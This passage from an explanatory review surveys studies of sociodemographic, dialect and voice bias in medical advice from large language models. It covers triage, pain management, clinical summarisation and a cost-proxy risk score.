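There is much more research on overt labels. *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, by Omar, Soffer and colleagues, appeared as a preprint in 2024, and a larger version was published in *Nature Medicine* the next year. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), the published study gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations, or about six for each combination of model, case and background.

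*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises results from nine models. The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients labelled Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other patients. They were also more likely to offer advanced scans to patients described as having a high income. The pattern appeared in all nine models, and clinical guidelines did not justify the differences.

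More care can harm patients. An unnecessary invasive procedure exposes a Black patient to risk without benefit, and an unnecessary mental health assessment can distract from a physical illness. The results are strong evidence that labels change models' advice, but they provide little evidence about dialect. In hiring, models treated Black names and AAE in opposite ways, so we cannot assume that they would also send AAE writers for more urgent care.

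Pain treatment is a harder test in one respect, because doctors have no objective measure of pain and rely on what they see and hear. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* tested 17 models on cases of acute and chronic pain, with the patient's race and sex either stated or implied by a name. None of the main study's 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the full set. Pain ratings were practically identical between groups. Results for opioid decisions were less precise, and a smaller first study with four models couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

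Answers varied far more between models than between patients. For the same white male patient, one model gave the high opioid dose in 6 percent of its answers and another in 93 percent, although the clinician who wrote the cases had recommended the low dose in all of them. A model that treats all groups equally may still give them all bad advice.

The two sets of results may conflict less than they seem to. Omar and colleagues tested many kinds of decisions and labels, while the pain study tested a narrow task with a fixed answer format. The pain study also cites an audit that compared triage decisions with patients' later outcomes. In that audit, a psychiatric history, homelessness or drug use led to harmful changes in priority, but race and language did not.

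### When is different advice a mistake?

Patients with the same symptoms should sometimes get different advice. Tang and colleagues give the example of sickle cell disease, which is more common in some groups than in others, so a patient's background can be a legitimate reason to look for it. The way a patient writes can also contain medical information, since a message that sounds confused may be a sign of actual confusion.

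One solution is to use doctors' judgement as the reference. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians assess cases from an enlarged version of the earlier study. Three physicians independently judged each original message, and their majority vote counted as the correct answer. Physicians also judged the altered messages, to test whether the change in style affected their decisions too. No physician saw two versions of the same case, so none could notice what the researchers had changed.

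This reference is imperfect, since individual physicians' answers matched it only 90.5 percent of the time. Doctors may also be biased. The pain study describes research in which half of a sample of white medical students and residents held false beliefs about biological differences between Black and white people. Those who held these beliefs rated a Black patient's pain lower. In a dialect test, the physicians who set the correct answer should therefore read the SAE version without knowing the patient's race. A second group could read the AAE version to show whether doctors also change their advice based on dialect.

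Gourabathina and colleagues found that most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and often did so even more when the messages were altered. Their 2025 study had emphasised the opposite risk, that altered messages lead models to withhold care. The two studies used different models, cases and measures, but both found that style makes the advice less reliable. A dialect speaker could be harmed by advice to seek too much care or too little.

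### Do more accurate models have smaller gaps?

*Sense and Sensitivity* measured the accuracy of five models and how much it fell when the style or stated gender changed. The last column includes only cases in which the physicians' majority opinion stayed the same, so a change in the model's advice is unlikely to reflect a real medical difference.

| Model | Accuracy on original messages (%) | Change after alterations (points) |
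|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.7 | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.9 | −13.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.7 | −3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 78.1 | −14.2 |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.2 | −1.3 |

Accuracy on the original messages did not predict how stable a model's advice was. Qwen and Llama were almost equally accurate on those messages, but Qwen's accuracy fell nearly four times as much as Llama's when the messages were changed. MedGemma, which is specialised for medicine, was the least accurate and the most stable. Stability alone is not very useful, however, because a model that told everyone to see a doctor would never change its advice. Always giving the more common answer would have scored about 84 to 85 percent, well above MedGemma.

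The study's more dramatic figures need caution. It reports that GPT-4o lost 10.1 points under the colourful tone, but the original accuracy came from all four sets of cases, and only two of those sets had tone changes. Some of the loss may be because those two sets were harder. The table above avoids this problem by comparing the same cases, but it isn't a fair comparison of models with doctors. It includes only cases on which the doctors held steady, which almost guarantees that they will look steady.

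Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, examined model size more directly. They had a model retell 1,000 medical exam cases in a clinician's voice and in two patients' voices, one focused on money and work and the other on family and tradition. Twelve open models with 3 to 24 billion parameters then answered the exam questions. The average error rate rose from 36.5 percent with the clinician's voice to 46.2 percent with the patients' voices. Larger models were more accurate (correlation 0.51), but the gap between voices had no detectable correlation with size (−0.06). With only 12 models, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

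In one case, the clinical version said that a patient with dementia had "no hallucinations", while the patient in the family-and-tradition version said that he did not see phantoms or spirits. Eight of 11 models chose the right diagnosis from the clinical version, but eight of 11 chose a form of dementia known for visual hallucinations when given the family-and-tradition version. This failure of comprehension resembles the models' lower accuracy on reasoning problems in AAE.

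These voices are not dialects either. Besides differing in style, the patients' accounts were more than twice as long as the clinical version and often added medical details. But the gap was about the same for shorter and longer accounts, and for accounts with few or many additions. In 84 cases, the account contained the whole original text word for word and the models still did 6.8 points worse, so the extra story itself seems to have interfered.

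A comparison of languages gives a more hopeful result for newer models. In *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning*, GPT-5, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.3 all triaged about 93 percent of cases correctly in English. In Polish, GPT-5 got 86.7 percent right, Qwen2.5 76.7 percent and Llama 3.3 75.9 percent. None of these gaps was statistically significant, and Polish is a standard language with a large written literature, unlike AAE. Still, models with similar scores in English can differ a lot in another language, so a developer can't infer a model's gap from its English score.

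Newer models also seem to respond to stated race differently from older ones. The pain study reused 50 cases from the Q-Pain dataset, on which GPT-2 and GPT-3 had shown significant differences between groups. In the newer models, no difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. This is the best sign in the medical research that a gap has closed, although the prompts and answer formats also changed. The result applies to overt labels and names, for which the hiring studies also found improvement, but not to dialect.

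Medical triage therefore doesn't yet provide a clear case of capability-harm divergence. More accurate models have sometimes been as sensitive to style as less accurate ones, or more so, but sensitivity doesn't consistently increase with accuracy. Most of the models in the studies of style are also old by the standards of late 2026, and a current model might do much better on the same tests.

### Rewriting the patient's account

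A model that reads clinical prose better than patients' own accounts might answer more accurately if it first rewrote the account as a clinical summary. Singh and colleagues tested this by having each model write such a summary and then answer from it alone. In the 11 models that could do this, the gap fell from 9.8 points to 4.7, and answers to the patients' accounts became 3.9 points more accurate. Telling models to ignore how the patient spoke removed only 14 percent of the gap.

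But the models also invented details. In 34 percent of the summaries of patients' accounts, they stated a numerical age that the patient had not given, and it was typically eight years off. Some summaries contained invented test results or doses. A clinic using this method would need to keep the patient's own words next to the summary so that a clinician could check the summary against them.

Rewriting may also work less well for dialect. Tang and colleagues translated the AAE health questions into SAE before searching, but this helped only the weaker retrievers and did not close the gap. If a translation turns *my chest be hurting* into "my chest hurts", the triage model's input no longer shows that the pain keeps coming back.

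### A risk score with the wrong target

A perfectly accurate model can still be unfair if it predicts the wrong thing. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a commercial risk score that US health systems used to select patients for extra care. The score predicted the cost of a patient's care as a substitute for how ill the patient was. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the score underestimated how much help Black patients needed. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* uses the case to show how such a substitute can build existing inequality into a prediction.

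Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one will receive $8,000 of care next year and the other $5,000, because the second has more trouble getting appointments. A mediocre model of cost might predict $7,000 and $6,000, while a perfect one would predict $8,000 and $5,000, making the second patient look even less in need. A more capable model therefore does more harm here, and the remedy is to predict illness instead of cost.

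A triage model trained to predict how staff handled past patient portal messages would learn any habit they had of treating messages in African American English (AAE) as less urgent. The more accurately it predicted their decisions, the more closely it would reproduce that bias. Training it on patients' outcomes would be better, but the records would still miss people who were told to stay at home, got worse and never came back.
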